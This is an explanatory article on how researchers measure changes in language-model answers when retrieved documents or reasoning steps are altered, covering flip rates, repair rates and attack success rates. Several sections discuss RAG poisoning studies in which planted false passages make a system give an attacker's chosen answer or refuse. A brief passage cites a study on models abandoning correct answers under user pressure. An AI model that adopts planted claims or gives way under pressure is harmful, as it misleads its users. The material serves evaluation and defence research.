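# Measuring how changes to retrieved documents and reasoning steps alter a language model's answers

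## What is changed, and what is measured, in these tests?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question before it writes an answer. Without documents, a model can draw only on its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. These stay fixed after training, so the model lacks last week's news and a company's private files, and some of what it learned is wrong or out of date. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a system that joined a text-generating model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. RAG is now the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters do not hold, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026).

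A language model that is given documents may answer without using them. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers change a document or a step in the model's written reasoning, then ask the question again. They do this for many questions and count how often the answer changes.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a RAG system splits the documents into chunks and builds an index of them. When a question comes in, a program called the retriever scores the chunks against it. Some retrievers match words, while others turn the question and each chunk into lists of numbers and compare those, which lets them find passages that say the same thing in different words. The system then usually pastes the few best chunks into the model's prompt next to the question, sometimes after another program has reordered or trimmed them. The retrieved text in the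 prompt is called the *context*.

The prompt also contains instructions, and the same model with the same documents can reasonably behave differently when these change. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) restricted the model to the documents it was given and had it write "Not enough information" when they did not settle the question. Other prompts let the model fall back on what it learned in training, or tell it to overrule a document that contradicts established facts.

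Tang and colleagues distinguish fixed pipelines, where a designer sets the order of the steps, from agentic systems, where the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Fixed pipelines are easier to test because in an agentic system, an edited document might change the next search as well as the answer. The researcher would then be comparing two runs that retrieved different documents.

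Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named this text a *chain of thought*, meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final answer. In one of their examples, a concert scheduled for 1 June 1943 was delayed by one day to today, and the question is what the date was ten days ago. The chain starts with today's date, 2 June, then counts back to 23 May. Wei and colleagues got models to write like this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers have trained newer "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought without such examples.

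A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from training alone. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicting information in code generation, gives a working definition of it as the model's response to the question in isolation. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared answering this way to a closed-book exam, for which a student has to memorise the material beforehand. A *closed-book answer* is the answer a model gives with no documents in the prompt. It is an imperfect measure of parametric knowledge, if only because the researcher has to change the instructions to get it. As Fasolino points out, "answer only from the context" makes no sense when there is no context.

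### One question through both tests

In an invented example, a user asks how old the bridge at Halvery was when a flood destroyed it. The retriever finds three documents. The first, a page of town history, gives the bridge's opening date as May 1911. The second, a newspaper article, reports that a flood destroyed it in October 1953. The third is about the ferry that replaced the bridge and contains neither date. The model writes a short chain of thought: the bridge opened in 1911, the flood came in 1953, and 1953 minus 1911 is 42. Its final answer is 42 years, which is correct.

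The researcher now changes 1911 to 1921 in the page of town history and leaves the question, the instructions and the other two documents as they were. A deliberate change to part of the input, with the rest held fixed, is a *perturbation*. The researcher runs the model again, and it writes a new chain of thought and a new answer. Anyone who believed the altered page would answer 32, so 32 is the planted answer.

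| Final answer | Outcome | One way it could come about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | Same answer | The model took 1911 from parametric knowledge and disregarded the page |
| 32 | Planted answer | The model subtracted the false year it found on the page |
| 41 | Another wrong answer | The model slipped in the arithmetic, as it might have done without any edit |
| "Not enough information" | Refusal | The model had a different year from training and would not choose between the two |

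The right-hand column gives only one possible explanation for each outcome. An answer of 42 could also come from a second document that mentioned the opening year, if the retriever had found one. A single answer can also combine outcomes. For example, a model may write that the town history gives 1921 and then add that the documents do not settle the matter, which both repeats the planted date and declines to answer. Fasolino encountered such answers and therefore recorded the use of a planted value separately from refusal.

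For the other test, the researcher changes the year on the page back to 1911 and edits the chain of thought from the original run, so that the step "the bridge opened in 1911" becomes "the bridge opened in 1921". The researcher deletes everything after that step, since the later steps still contain the old subtraction and the old answer. The edited reasoning is then placed at the start of the model's response, and the model continues it as if it had written it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes a set-up of this sort.

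The same four outcomes are possible, but they come about differently because the page in the prompt has the right year again and the false year is in the model's own reasoning. If the model answers 32, it has continued from the false step. If it answers 42, it may have used the page to correct the error, or it may have reached 42 without using the written step.

The test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A language model inserts a mistake into one sentence of a chain of thought, and the original model then writes the rest. The paper's worked example is a multiple-choice problem in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The mistake changes 24% to 20%, and the continued reasoning arrives at 6%, which is not among the choices. The model then picks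 4.67%, one of the wrong choices. The altered step changed the answer, but a researcher who looked only for 6% would have missed it.

### Why accuracy is not enough

RAG systems are usually evaluated by scoring their final answers. The original answer about the bridge scores as correct, but the score doesn't show where the 42 came from. The model may have read both dates in the documents. It may have learned the answer in training, perhaps from an article about Halvery, and written a subtraction that played no part in producing it. Or both sources may have given the same number, and either would have been enough. Models do sometimes answer from memory when given documents. Lewis and colleagues found that their system was sometimes right even when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer.

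Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Suppose the retrieved document repeats the popular belief that it does. A model that answers "yes" is wrong, possibly because it followed the document. A model that answers "no" may have spotted the false claim, or it may have ignored the document and relied on memory. Tang and colleagues add that when a system gets a question wrong, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the model ignored the relevant document or the retriever never found it.

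Perturbation tests avoid part of this problem because the researcher knows which document was in the prompt and what was wrong with it, and can compare the answers before and after the change. It is harder to infer *reliance*, the extent to which the document or step produced the answer, because that depends heavily on what the model would have answered from memory.

When the context supports a different answer from the model's parametric knowledge, researchers speak of a *knowledge conflict*. It can arise without anyone tampering. In an example from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), *Memory vs. Context?*, a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final has Argentina as the reigning football champions, while a newer text has Spain beating Argentina in that final. Here the document is right and the memory is stale. (Fouilhé and colleagues note that the term also covers documents that contradict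 each other, and a model whose own answers vary with the phrasing of the question. The conflict between context and parametric knowledge is the relevant one here.)

A perturbation creates a knowledge conflict only if it contradicts something stored in the model's parameters. If the model never learned anything about the bridge at Halvery, changing 1911 to 1921 creates no conflict, and 32 is the only answer supported by the information it has. If the model did learn the right year, the same edit creates a conflict, and an answer of 32 means the model used the document's year instead of the one it had learned.

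### The choices behind every test

Anyone designing such a test has to decide what to change, which questions to count, and what qualifies as a changed answer. These choices differ between studies, which is the main reason their percentages are hard to compare.

**What to change.** Fasolino altered single facts inside a passage by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "never". Changing the year the bridge opened is the same kind of edit. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) instead removed a whole document, replaced it with a passage on the same topic that did not support the answer, or added a second copy of it, leaving the other documents unchanged. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) distinguish edits that mislead from edits that only withhold information. If the passage gives the false year 1921, the model has to contradict it to answer correctly, whereas if the sentence about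 the opening is deleted, the model can still answer from memory if it knows the year. Yang and colleagues chose edits that resemble everyday faults, such as typing errors, scanning errors and old versions that nobody removed, so these tests are relevant to ordinary neglect as well as sabotage.

Where in the system the edit happens also matters. Fasolino changed passages after retrieval, which guarantees that the altered text reaches the model. Yang and colleagues stored altered documents in the index for the retriever to fetch. Editing before retrieval may affect whether the retriever finds anything, so they recorded how often it returned nothing.

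An intended edit may leave the text unchanged. For example, a rule that changes numbers has no effect on a document without any, and a researcher who does not check will count that document as perturbed.

Tests on chains of thought use an even wider range of changes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts and faulty steps, as well as random characters, unrelated encyclopedia text and harmless rewordings. They made these changes at several points in the reasoning, because an early mistake gives the model more steps in which to recover or to build on the mistake.

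**Which questions to count.** Most studies count only the questions that the model first answered correctly, the *baseline-correct set*, because the model has no correct answer to lose on the others. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes this as standard practice in work on written reasoning, where it separates failures of the test from inability to do the task. Von Recum and colleagues were stricter and kept only the problems that every model in their study had solved.

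Studies differ in the condition under which the original answer must be correct. Fasolino required a correct answer with the unaltered documents in the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classes a question as "known" if the model answered it correctly with no documents (closed-book). A model that never learned about Halvery would get the bridge question right under Fasolino's condition but wrong closed-book, so only Fasolino would count it. Closed-book selection keeps questions that the model may still answer from memory after a document is altered, while Fasolino's condition also admits questions for which the document was the only source. The two sets would therefore probably produce different rates, even for the same model and the same edit.

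**What counts as a changed answer.** A program usually decides whether an answer has changed by comparing strings of text. Roberts and colleagues found answers marked wrong for differences as small as "April 15" against "April 15th". Wrong answers can also be marked correct. If the right answer is Paris and the model writes "Madrid, not Paris", a program that searches for "Paris" will accept it. Jain and Vedam report both a strict match and a softer one that accepts different forms of the same number and answers whose words largely overlap.

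The decision is harder still because many models can give different answers to the same prompt. Von Recum and colleagues had each model continue from the altered reasoning eight times. In their main measure, a problem survived the change if at least five of the eight final answers were correct. A study that runs each question once has no such protection against random variation.

Researchers must also decide how to count refusals. In one of their tests, Chen and colleagues grouped refusals and hedged answers with wrong answers, and they warn that the combined count therefore does not show how often the model accepted the false claim. For example, suppose four questions like the one about the bridge each end in a different one of the table's four outcomes. Counting every loss of the correct answer gives three changes out of four, while counting only planted answers gives one.

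## How is a success rate computed over the questions a model answers correctly?

A perturbation test produces two answers to each question, one before the change and one after it. To compute a rate from these pairs, researchers choose which kind of pair to count and which number of questions to divide by, and both choices affect the result.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 200 questions with the retrieved documents in its prompt. For each question, the researcher then inserts a false value into one document, such as a wrong opening year for the bridge at Halvery, and runs the model again.

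| | Right afterwards | Planted answer | Other new wrong answer | Same wrong answer as before | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right at baseline | 98 | 28 | 14 | – | 140 |
| Wrong at baseline | 12 | 16 | 4 | 28 | 60 |
| All questions | 110 | 44 | 18 | 28 | 200 |

The 42 questions that went from right to wrong are *flips*, and 28 of them ended in the planted answer. The 12 that went from wrong to right are *repairs*. On another 20, the model changed one wrong answer to another. The usual measures all come from these counts.

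| Measure | Formula | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional flip rate | flips ÷ questions right at baseline | 42 ÷ 140 = 30% |
| Repair rate | repairs ÷ questions wrong at baseline | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Answer-change rate | all changed answers ÷ all questions | (42 + 12 + 20) ÷ 200 = 37% |
| Absolute accuracy drop | accuracy before − accuracy after | 70% − 55% = 15 points |
| Relative accuracy drop | absolute drop ÷ accuracy before | 15 ÷ 70 = 21.4% |
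| Attack success rate, all questions | planted answers ÷ all questions | 44 ÷ 200 = 22% |
| Attack success rate, baseline-correct set | planted answers among questions right at baseline ÷ questions right at baseline | 28 ÷ 140 = 20% |

The flip rate is "conditional" because it covers only questions the model answered correctly at baseline. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of altered French inputs, reports such a rate, the share of originally correct predictions that become incorrect. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) defines a single flip as the product of two terms, one equal to 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and the other equal to 1 if it gets the altered problem wrong. A researcher still has to choose which questions to average this product over. In the example, the average is 21% over all 200 questions and 30% over the 140 the model answered correctly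 at baseline.

### Any wrong answer, or the planted one

The 30% consists of 20% (28 questions) where the model gave the planted answer and 10% (14 questions) where it gave some other wrong answer. A model that gives exactly the false value probably took it from the altered document, while the other 14 losses may include refusals, slips and chance variation. The full 42 are the right count for measuring how often the user loses a correct answer after the edit, and the 28 are the right count for measuring how often the model adopted the false value.

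Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) use both criteria in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*. They look for small edits that make a text classifier change its label. Their program keeps revising an edit until the classifier predicts the target label, but the "label flipping rate" they report counts any change of label. The two criteria agree for film reviews, which can only be labelled positive or negative, but they can differ for news articles on four topics. For example, an edit meant to turn a world story into a sports story still counts if the classifier labels it business.

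That label flipping rate is an answer-change rate, since it covers every item whether or not the first label was correct. It can be computed without knowing the right answers, but it adds together losses, repairs and moves from one wrong answer to another. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed roughly 19.5% of their answers under one kind of perturbation, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4.1-Nano flipped more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often moved between wrong ones. This is possible, but the flipping rates and accuracy losses do not establish it, because Qwen2.5-7B would also show the smaller loss if it had repaired more answers. Deciding between these explanations requires separate counts of losses,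 repairs and moves between wrong answers.

### Flips, repairs and accuracy

Accuracy hides repairs in a similar way. Write *N* for the number of questions, *C* for those right at baseline, *F* for flips and *R* for repairs. Accuracy before the perturbation is *C*/*N*. Afterwards the model has lost *F* correct answers and gained *R*, so accuracy is (*C* − *F* + *R*)/*N*. The absolute drop is the difference between them, (*F* − *R*)/*N*. Dividing that by the original accuracy, *C*/*N*, cancels *N*:

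relative accuracy drop = (*F* − *R*) ÷ *C*

In the example, the relative drop is (42 − 12) ÷ 140, or 21.4%. It equals the conditional flip rate minus *R*/*C*, so the two measures match only when there are no repairs. The relative drop is negative if repairs outnumber flips, whereas the conditional flip rate is never negative because it is one count divided by another. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), which tests models on text with typing errors and similar noise, uses the relative drop and gives its range as 0 to 1, which is correct only if the noise never raises accuracy.

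Accuracy can rise even when a model loses a large share of its correct answers. Suppose a weaker model gets 60 of the 200 questions right at baseline and has the same flip rate (30%) and repair rate (20%) as before. It loses 18 of its 60 correct answers and repairs 28 of its 140 wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 30% to 35% and its relative accuracy drop is −16.7%. The two models are equally likely to lose a correct answer, but the weaker one has far more wrong answers to repair.

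For the same reason, two accuracy figures don't determine the flip rate. If a study reports only that accuracy fell from 70% to 55% on 200 questions, at least 30 of the 140 correct answers flipped, and as many as 90 may have, if all 60 wrong answers became correct. The conditional flip rate could be anything from 21.4% to 64.3%.

Repairs are common enough for this to matter in practice. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a test in which swapping easily confused words in multiple-choice science questions left accuracy almost unchanged on every model, although around fifty answers changed on each. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. They ran each question 20 times without the strings and 20 times with them, and took the difference in the share of correct answers, Δ. Averaging Δ over all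 questions gives the change in accuracy. They also averaged its size without the sign:

average absolute change = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ*ₙ*|) ÷ *N*

For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the average change was 0.0 points. The average absolute change was 4.3 points after Zhang and colleagues subtracted an estimate of what random variation alone would produce. Among the 10% of questions with the largest drops, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 19.7 points. If they had run each question only once per condition, every Δ would have been −1, 0 or 1, and the average absolute change would have been (*F* + *R*)/*N*. In the 200-question example, that is 27%, which is lower than the answer-change rate of 37% because it leaves out the 20 questions on which one wrong answer replaced another.

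### Why researchers restrict the count

The main reason to count only questions the model answered correctly at baseline is that an error it would have made anyway is not evidence that the altered document did harm. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) uses this argument to justify computing a rate only over questions the model can answer without documents.

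Counting only the questions a model first answered correctly also helps when models differ in accuracy. In the experiment with pseudo-words, GPT-4.1 got only 3.8% of the questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and its average absolute change was 1.0 point. Zhang and colleagues point out that this small change may partly reflect a floor effect rather than stability, because a model with so few correct answers has little room to change. Dividing the number of correct answers that become wrong by the number that were correct at first removes this limit, since a model that loses all of its few correct answers gets a flip rate of 100%.

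Counting only the questions a model answers correctly makes the sample smaller. At 3.8% accuracy, a model answers only about 19 of 500 questions correctly. In the invented test, 42 flips out of 140 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 38%. With the same flip rate on 19 questions, the interval would be about 40 points wide.

A restricted count also leaves out the other questions. In the example, it omits the 12 repairs and the 16 questions on which the model replaced its own wrong answer with the planted one. The user loses no correct answer in those 16 cases, but a security researcher would care about them because somebody else has chosen what the user reads. They also help show whether the model uses its documents, because a model that switches from its own wrong answer to the planted one has probably read it in the context.

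The restriction also complicates comparisons between models, because each model has its own baseline-correct set. For all six models in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the flips clustered among questions on which the model had originally given its top two answers nearly equal probability. A model that narrowly gets many such questions right will tend to have a high flip rate. A second model that gets them wrong from the start may look sturdier, because they are left out of its count. Counting only problems that every model solved, as von Recum and colleagues did, avoids this, but those problems tend to be easy, and the rate may not hold for harder ones.

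### Correct under which condition?

The baseline for correctness can be the model's answer with no documents, with clean documents, or with an intact chain of thought, and the success rate measures something different in each case.

| Correct at baseline with | What the flip rate then measures |
| --- | --- |
| No documents | How often the model gives up a correct answer it could produce from memory, once it has the altered documents |
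| Clean documents | How often altering a document spoils an answer that the RAG system was getting right |
| An intact chain of thought | How often altering a step spoils an answer that the model reaches when it continues from the unaltered steps |

The invented test used clean documents. Suppose the researcher also runs all 200 questions closed-book and finds that, of the 140 it answered correctly with documents, the model can answer 80 from memory and needs the documents for the other 60. If 16 of the 42 flips are among the 80 and 26 are among the 60, the flip rate is 20% for questions the model knew and 43.3% for questions it had to look up. The overall rate of 30% is an average of the two, weighted by the number of questions of each kind. A different mix of questions could change it a lot even if the model treated documents the same way.

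Selecting on closed-book answers separates out the questions the model knew, but it also includes any that the model gets right from memory and wrong once it sees the clean documents, perhaps because the documents are confusing or out of date. Suppose there are 10 such questions, and the model still gets them wrong after the edit. The closed-book baseline-correct set now has 90 questions, of which 26 end up wrong, a rate of 28.9%, but 10 of those 26 were already wrong with the clean documents. A closed-book baseline compares a prompt without documents to a prompt with altered ones, so it combines the effect of adding documents with the effect of changing them. Separating the two effects requires a run with clean documents as well.

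Tests on reasoning have a similar problem. Counting only the questions a model answers correctly from an intact chain of reasoning excludes those it would get wrong even with sound steps. But this doesn't show that the model needed the steps, since some questions are easy enough to answer without any.

### One name for several attack success rates

The attack success rate comes mostly from research on *poisoning*, in which an attacker adds false documents to the collection a RAG system searches. Much of this research divides the number of successes by the number of questions tested. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate as the fraction of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. It reports 97% for its default model on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. Without an attack, the system answered 70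 of those questions correctly, so at least 27 of the 97 successes were on questions it had already answered wrongly or not answered.

In this case the choice of divisor hardly affects the success rate. The attack failed on only three of the 100 questions, so the rate among the 70 that were right at baseline must be between 95.7% and 100%. With 60 successes instead of 97, it could be anywhere from 43% to 86%. The divisor matters most for rates in the middle of the range, which are likely when testing a defence or a more careful model.

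A success rate over "all questions" can depend on how those questions were chosen. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success rate and accuracy as fractions of the total number of queries. However, its main experiments use queries on which the attack had already worked, so the success rate without a defence is 100% throughout its comparison of defences. This is a sensible baseline for measuring how many answers a defence recovers, but it does not measure how vulnerable the system was.

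*GuardRAG* (2026) divides by the number of evaluated queries, including those for which the retriever fetched no planted document. The resulting rate describes the whole system, but it understates how often the model adopts a false value from a document it receives, because the model cannot adopt a value it was not given. If the altered document had reached the model for only 160 of the 200 invented questions, the 44 planted answers would be 22% of all questions but 27.5% of those for which the model received the false value.

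Some systems give the attacker's answer even without an attack. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, with and without planted passages. With clean documents, 17 responses contained the attacker's answer. With one planted passage per question, 60 did, but only 46 of these were new, meaning that the clean run had not given the attacker's answer to the same question. With five planted passages, 96 did, and 79 were new. The gap was much smaller on Natural Questions, where 62 of 64 were new with one passage, so the error from ignoring the clean run depends heavily on the questions.

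Researchers differ in how they handle questions for which the model already gives the planted answer before the attack. *ToxicRAG* (2026) keeps all target questions in the divisor but counts a success only if the model did not already make the planted claim in its clean answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, choose questions for which the planted answer never appears without an attack. Suppose that in the invented test, 10 of the 28 wrong answers that stayed the same were already the planted answer before the attack.

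| Counted as a success | Divided by | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted answer afterwards | All questions | 54 ÷ 200 = 27% |
| Planted answer afterwards but not before | All questions | 44 ÷ 200 = 22% |
| Planted answer afterwards | Questions without the planted answer before | 44 ÷ 190 = 23.2% |
| Planted answer afterwards | Questions right at baseline | 28 ÷ 140 = 20% |

Success rates for attacks that aim to cause a refusal need to be computed over the questions the system answered without the attack, whether or not those answers were correct. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studies planted documents that stop a system from answering. When it tests whether such a document also works on a second model, it counts only questions that both models originally answered, because there is no point in blocking an answer the system wasn't giving.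 *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) also removes questions that the system fails to answer without an attack, and reports that leaving them in inflates the success rate on all three of its datasets.

Studies also differ in how they decide whether a response gives the planted answer. Consider the response "One page implies 32 years, but the bridge was 42 years old." *GuardRAG* counts an attack as successful if the planted answer appears anywhere in the response, and counts the response as accurate if the correct answer appears anywhere, so this response would count as both. Under the rule in *Architecture Matters* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the response contains the planted answer and does not produce the correct one, so this attack would fail.

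Text matching seems to agree with a judge's reading more closely in some studies than in others. Zou and colleagues found that text matching and human judgement gave similar success rates, for example 97% against 98% with their default model and 92% against 87% with GPT-3.5. Dahal and Xiong found a much larger gap. With one planted passage, 60 of their 100 HotpotQA answers contained the planted string, but a language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it, with 9 more uncertain. One possible reason is that Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, which usually filled the context, whereas a model that sees one false passage among four genuine ones has more reason to mention the false claim and reject it.

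Text matching can also distort a comparison between two versions of a system. When Dahal and Xiong added a defence called TrustRAG, the planted string disappeared from 20 answers and appeared in 20 others, so the success rate stayed at 60%. They read all 40 pairs of answers and found that 16 of the removals were real, but only 6 of the introductions were. In the other 14, the defended system mentioned the planted answer while questioning or rejecting it.

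All of this makes it hard to compare success rates across papers. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues includes the attack from *PoisonedRAG*, which succeeds 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% in the original paper. Zhang, Xin and colleagues say the difference is probably due to the language model, since the original one is no longer available. But they also used their own set of questions, screened out those that already produced the planted answer, and had a language model grade the responses instead of matching text. They report accuracy too, which makes the 62% easier to interpret. 27% of the answers were still correct, which leaves about 11% that were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

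## How many of the lost answers would have been lost anyway?

A model can lose a correct answer even when its documents contain nothing false. Yigit-Sert measured how often this happens on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. With no documents (closed-book), GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then asked again with three passages in the prompt. The *Parametric Override Rate* is the share of the correct closed-book answers that the model lost when given the passages, so it is a conditional flip rate with a closed-book baseline.

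A program retrieved the clean passages from Wikipedia by searching for each question together with its correct answer. For the misleading passages, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote confident explanations that subtly contradicted the correct answer. After reading them, a model changed its answer for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion. Two further conditions mixed the two kinds of passage. The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions in small samples.

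| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o: lost, of 74 | Interval | LLaMA-3.1-8B: lost, of 48 | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three clean | 28 (37.8%) | 28–49% | 20 (41.7%) | 29–56% |
| Two clean, one misleading | 31 (41.9%) | 31–53% | 23 (47.9%) | 34–62% |
| One clean, two misleading | 34 (45.9%) | 35–57% | 28 (58.3%) | 44–71% |
| Three misleading | 42 (56.8%) | 45–67% | 27 (56.3%) | 42–69% |

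LLaMA's rates fit a total of 48 questions, not 49. The published 41.7% matches 20 losses out of 48, while 20 out of 49 would be 40.8% and 21 out of 49 would be 42.9%. One question seems to be missing from the count.

False content accounts for only part of the 56.8% of answers that GPT-4o lost. The model lost 42 answers with misleading passages and 28 with clean ones, a difference of 14 questions, or 18.9 percentage points. For LLaMA the difference is 7 questions, or 14.6 points. Yigit-Sert also describes a sharp break in LLaMA's results when a second passage is misleading, but this is a difference of five questions, and LLaMA did slightly better when the third passage was misleading too.

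Yigit-Sert suggests that clean passages led to so many lost answers because automatic retrieval left some noise and gaps in them. The study's confidence scores suggest that hedging also contributed. Each answer received 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.607 higher on average with misleading passages than with clean ones. Since no answer can score above 2, the 28 wrong answers with clean passages averaged at most 0.393, so at least 17 of them scored zero. The same calculation shows that at least 12 of LLaMA's 20 scored zero. The models therefore probably hedged in many of the "overridden" answers, perhaps because the prompt told them to use passages that did not settle the question.

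Yigit-Sert argues for counting only these questions, treating one correct closed-book answer as proof of stable knowledge. But a model can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time.

### Flips without a false document

Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. The *temperature* setting controls how often they draw a less likely token. At temperature zero they should always take the most likely one, but in practice hosted models are still not repeatable. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that repeated runs at fixed settings can move accuracy by a few points, and that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small numerical differences between runs matter for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly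 at all near 0 or 1, so rerunning a prompt mostly risks changing answers that depend on a close choice between tokens.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer consistent if it came up at least nine times.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Consistent and correct |
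| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 58% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 78% |

The smaller model's accuracy fell by only three points between the two temperatures, but the share of questions it answered consistently fell by 29 points. At temperature 1.0, it averaged 61.6% correct but was reliably correct on only 43% of questions. If a researcher ran it once to find the baseline-correct set, roughly 30% of that set would be questions the model does not reliably get right. For the larger model, the figure is about 3%.

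The problem persists in newer models and at temperature zero. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, five times each at temperature zero. The consistency score is 1 if all five answers agree and falls by 0.2 with each change of answer. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.88, or around 0.6 to 0.7 changes in five runs. An irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points but barely changed average consistency. So a perturbation can lower accuracy without making answers less consistent, and a test that measured only consistency would have missed this effect.

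In *TempPerturb-Eval*, Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025) tested RAG by removing, replacing or masking parts of the supporting text for 600 HotpotQA questions, and ran each condition three times. In most of the five models, temperature affected the variability of the output more than the type of perturbation did. The GPT models deteriorated at temperatures of 1.4 and above and the Llama models at 0.6 and above, while deepseek-reasoner barely changed. Zhou and colleagues scored how similar each response was to a reference sentence, so their results don't show how many flips temperature adds.

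The perturbation can also add randomness. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a model that always picks the most likely token and gave each retrieved chunk a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one. Across three random seeds, the share of exactly correct answers had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the configuration. The model added no randomness, so this spread came from which chunks the program replaced.

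Grading errors add more flips. Strict text matching can record a flip when only the format of an answer changes. Human and model graders avoid most of these flips but make mistakes of their own. When a second model regraded 2,750 of Akimitsu's responses, it agreed with the first on 97.6%. Suppose a grader misjudges a random 2% of both right and wrong answers, and a model correctly answers the same 140 of 200 questions before and after an edit. The grader marks about 138 answers right before the edit and about four of those wrong after it, so the measured flip rate is 2.8% although no answer changed.

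How non-answers are counted can affect the result far more than that. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared how models respond to emotional and to plain objections from a user. For one small model, the odds ratio between the two was 0.41 when only switches to a wrong answer counted (p = 0.003). When abandoning the answer without giving another also counted, the odds ratio was 1.47, which is in the opposite direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.079). For two larger models, the direction was the same under both rules. The counting rule matters for RAG because, as Zhou and colleagues found, removing or replacing sentences often leads a model to reply that the document does not contain the answer.

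### Lucky guesses

Some baseline-correct answers were never knowledge in the first place. Take 200 questions with four options each and a model that scores 55%. Assume that it either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If *k* is the share it knows, then

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4 = 0.55, so *k* = 0.40

The model reliably answers 80 questions and guesses on another 120, getting 30 of those right. Its baseline-correct set therefore has 110 questions, 30 of which (27.3%) it answers correctly by luck.

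Suppose the researcher makes an edit that doesn't change what the model knows but makes it guess again. Three quarters of the lucky answers, 22.5 on average, become wrong, so the conditional flip rate is 22.5 ÷ 110, or 20.5%. These losses don't lower accuracy on average, because the model also gains 22.5 correct answers among the 90 it first got wrong.

Subtracting 20.5% from the observed rate only partly corrects it. If a real perturbation produced a flip rate of 35%, 38.5 answers would be lost, of which 22.5 would be redrawn guesses and 16 would be real losses. Those 16 are 14.5% of the baseline-correct set but 20% of the 80 correct answers that were not guesses.

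Real models rarely guess evenly among all the options, so the example is only a guide. A lucky guess is less likely on an open question, where the answer might be a year such as 1911. But some open questions are choices between two things. One of Yigit-Sert's questions is whether Harvard University or Newton's laws of motion came first, and a random guess between the two would be right half the time.

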